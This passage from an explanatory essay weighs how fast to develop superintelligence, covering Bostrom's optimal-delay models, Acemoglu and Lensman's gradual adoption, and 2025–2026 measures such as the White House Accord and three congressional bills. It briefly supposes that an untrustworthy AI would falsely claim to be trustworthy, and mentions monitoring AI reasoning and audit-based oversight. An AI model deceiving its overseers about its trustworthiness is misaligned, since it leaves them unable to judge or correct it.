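| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

These waits are probably too short. The 2.5% death rate comes from spreading deaths evenly over an average of 40 remaining years, but most people alive today are young and will die much later. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. Using that rate raises the best wait in the example from eight months to about 11 years. The actual best wait would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate of today's population will rise as people age. Valuing each future year 3% less than the one before also lengthens the wait, from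 eight months to 2.6 years.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers build AGI, when they can test the real system instead of guessing what it will be like. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. This plan depends on developers being able to pause when they have a valuable product ready and competitors close behind.

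The best date also differs from person to person, since someone who is 80 or seriously ill has less time to wait than a healthy 20-year-old. Bostrom deliberately counts only people alive today. In 2003 he argued that if future generations also count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the new paper as mostly a case for rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that his models do not imply a particular policy on their own.

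Governments could also pay to make AI safer. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), Jones points out that if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country's yearly output per person. In most of the cases he examines, spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk is worthwhile, even ignoring the benefits to future generations. His central estimate is nearly 16% of GDP. But that estimate assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the risk that money can remove, and nobody knows how much spending would reduce the risk.

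### Gradual adoption

Society can also adopt AI in some sectors before others. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some sectors can switch back, but others can't, and the damage there continues. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after learning that they harmed students.

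In their main example, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back, and the damage in a sector is one to five times what that sector produces. Each year without a disaster is some evidence that none is coming, so the probability falls to about 8% after 20 such years and about 3% after 40. The best policy is to start with the least dangerous sectors and add others as confidence grows. If the new technology raises growth from 2% a year to 2.6%, this gradual adoption takes about 40 years.

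If the technology raises growth to 3.8%, adoption should take longer still, almost 60 years. A more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also means that a short delay loses less of the benefit, because most of it lies further in the future. But faster growth is a reason to adopt more slowly only if the damage would exceed what the technology produces, and otherwise it is a reason to adopt sooner.

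Companies adopt too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. A social media company, for instance, might be among the first to adopt because it could profit from AI-written disinformation that harms democracy. A tax on all uses of AI would slow adoption everywhere without changing who adopts first. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until it has a longer record elsewhere.

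The long delays depend on some assumptions that favour waiting. People in the model learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. If they could learn only by using it, small trials would be worth more than waiting. The model also assumes that the technology saves no lives, which is one reason the delays are so much longer than Bostrom's. The model requires growth to stay below 4% a year, so it can't describe explosive growth.

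### What delay costs

If superintelligence would lead to cures, delaying it by a year delays all of them by a year, even if the first would take a decade to reach patients. If poor people would share in the resulting economic growth, delay would also prolong poverty. Roughly 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, and an extra dollar helps them far more than it helps the average American.

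A pause limited to the most capable general systems would do less harm than a broader one, because researchers could still use narrow systems such as AlphaFold to develop medicines. If those medicines worked, extending the pause would do less harm too. Bostrom notes that if an effective treatment for ageing arrived first, most people could expect to live through a pause of several decades.

Rivals limit how long a careful developer can usefully wait. Suppose a company is a year ahead of its closest rival, and a year of testing would cut the risk from its system from 20% to 12%. The rival would launch with a risk of 25%. Testing for the year is better than launching at once, but if the company tests for 13 months, the rival launches first and everybody faces a 25% risk.

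Even a pause that covers everyone could backfire. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways, including a military exemption that moves research out of public view. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly once the pause ends. Governments might never lift the pause, though setting an end date or conditions for ending it would make that less likely.

### Problems to leave to later AI

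In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can leave some problems for aligned superintelligence to solve, but that others will come too early or have solutions that work only if people start beforehand. Designing a better tax system can probably wait, since a trustworthy AI could do it faster and better. But people need to find out whether the AI is trustworthy before they rely on it, because an untrustworthy one would also claim to be trustworthy. Defences against AI-designed weapons also have to exist before the weapons do.

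Agreements to share power have to come early for a different reason, which is that both sides will want to share only while neither knows who will win. Suppose two countries expect average consumption to rise tenfold, and each has an even chance of getting nine-tenths of the total. The winner would consume 18 times as much as today and the loser twice as much. With risk aversion of 2, a year of life would be worth 6.94 to the winner and 6.5 to the loser, or 6.72 on average. Equal shares would give both 6.9, so both should agree to share beforehand. Once one of them knows it has won, it prefers 6.94 to 6.9. A superintelligent adviser could explain to the winner why sharing was fair, but the winner would no longer face the uncertainty that made sharing attractive.

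Early decisions can also last because the people who benefit from them gain the power to block changes. This is called lock-in. In 1787, delegates from the American states agreed to give every state two senators, and wrote into the Constitution that no state could lose its equal vote without its consent. Virginia then had roughly 13 times as many people as Delaware, while California now has nearly 70 times as many as Wyoming. Wyoming can still refuse to give up its equal vote. People can understand this problem without a superintelligence, and having one would not make Wyoming agree to a change.

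MacAskill and Moorhouse want work to begin now on rules for claiming resources in space and on the rights of digital beings, in case some AI systems deserve moral consideration. But people who decide early know less and could make their mistakes permanent. A temporary ban on claiming territory in space, for example, would be safer than a permanent division of it, because it would leave the final decision to people who know more.

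### Instruments that affect the pace

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Governments would have to turn the statement into law and decide which systems it covered before anyone had built a superintelligence. They could limit the computing power used for training, but if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, after four years developers could achieve within a fixed limit what would originally have taken 81 times as much computing power.

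In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord argues that a ban and a treaty between the United States and China on superintelligence are both possible. He would also immediately ban AI whose written reasoning people cannot monitor, a narrower ban that would be easier to define.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed in September 2026, does not limit what anyone may build. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, and deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The companies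 face no penalty for missing these deadlines (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding.

An auditor could still give a company's board a reason to delay a dangerous model. But companies hire their own auditors, who don't always stand up to them. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while Enron was paying it about a million dollars a week. Outsiders also know little about the government's voluntary reviews of advanced models, which followed an executive order in June. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump in September to publish the rules for these reviews.

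Three proposals in Congress would go further, though none is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to "The strongest AI bills yet", a December 2026 article in the newsletter Transformer.

| Measure | What it could stop | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence, if governments adopted it | Nobody yet |
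| White House Accord | A release, if a company's board acts on an audit | The companies themselves |
| FRONTIER Act | Models the regulator finds dangerous, but with no binding federal safety standards | The new regulator |
| MONITOR Act | The release of any advanced model without approval | The new regulator |
| SAFE AI Act | Dangerous models, and capabilities that grow too fast | The new regulator, with evaluators inside the companies, and the courts |

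Requiring approval before release protects customers, but a company could still use an unreleased model to do AI research, which is where an intelligence explosion would begin. Of the three, the SAFE AI Act deals with this most directly, through its evaluators and its limits on the growth of capabilities. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Liability, like the taxes that Acemoglu and Lensman propose, makes companies pay for more of the damage they cause. But a company worth a trillion dollars can't pay for ten trillion dollars of damage, and nobody could sue after an extinction.

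All three proposals apply only to the United States, and speed is a problem even there. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, developers would have about 32 times as much by then.
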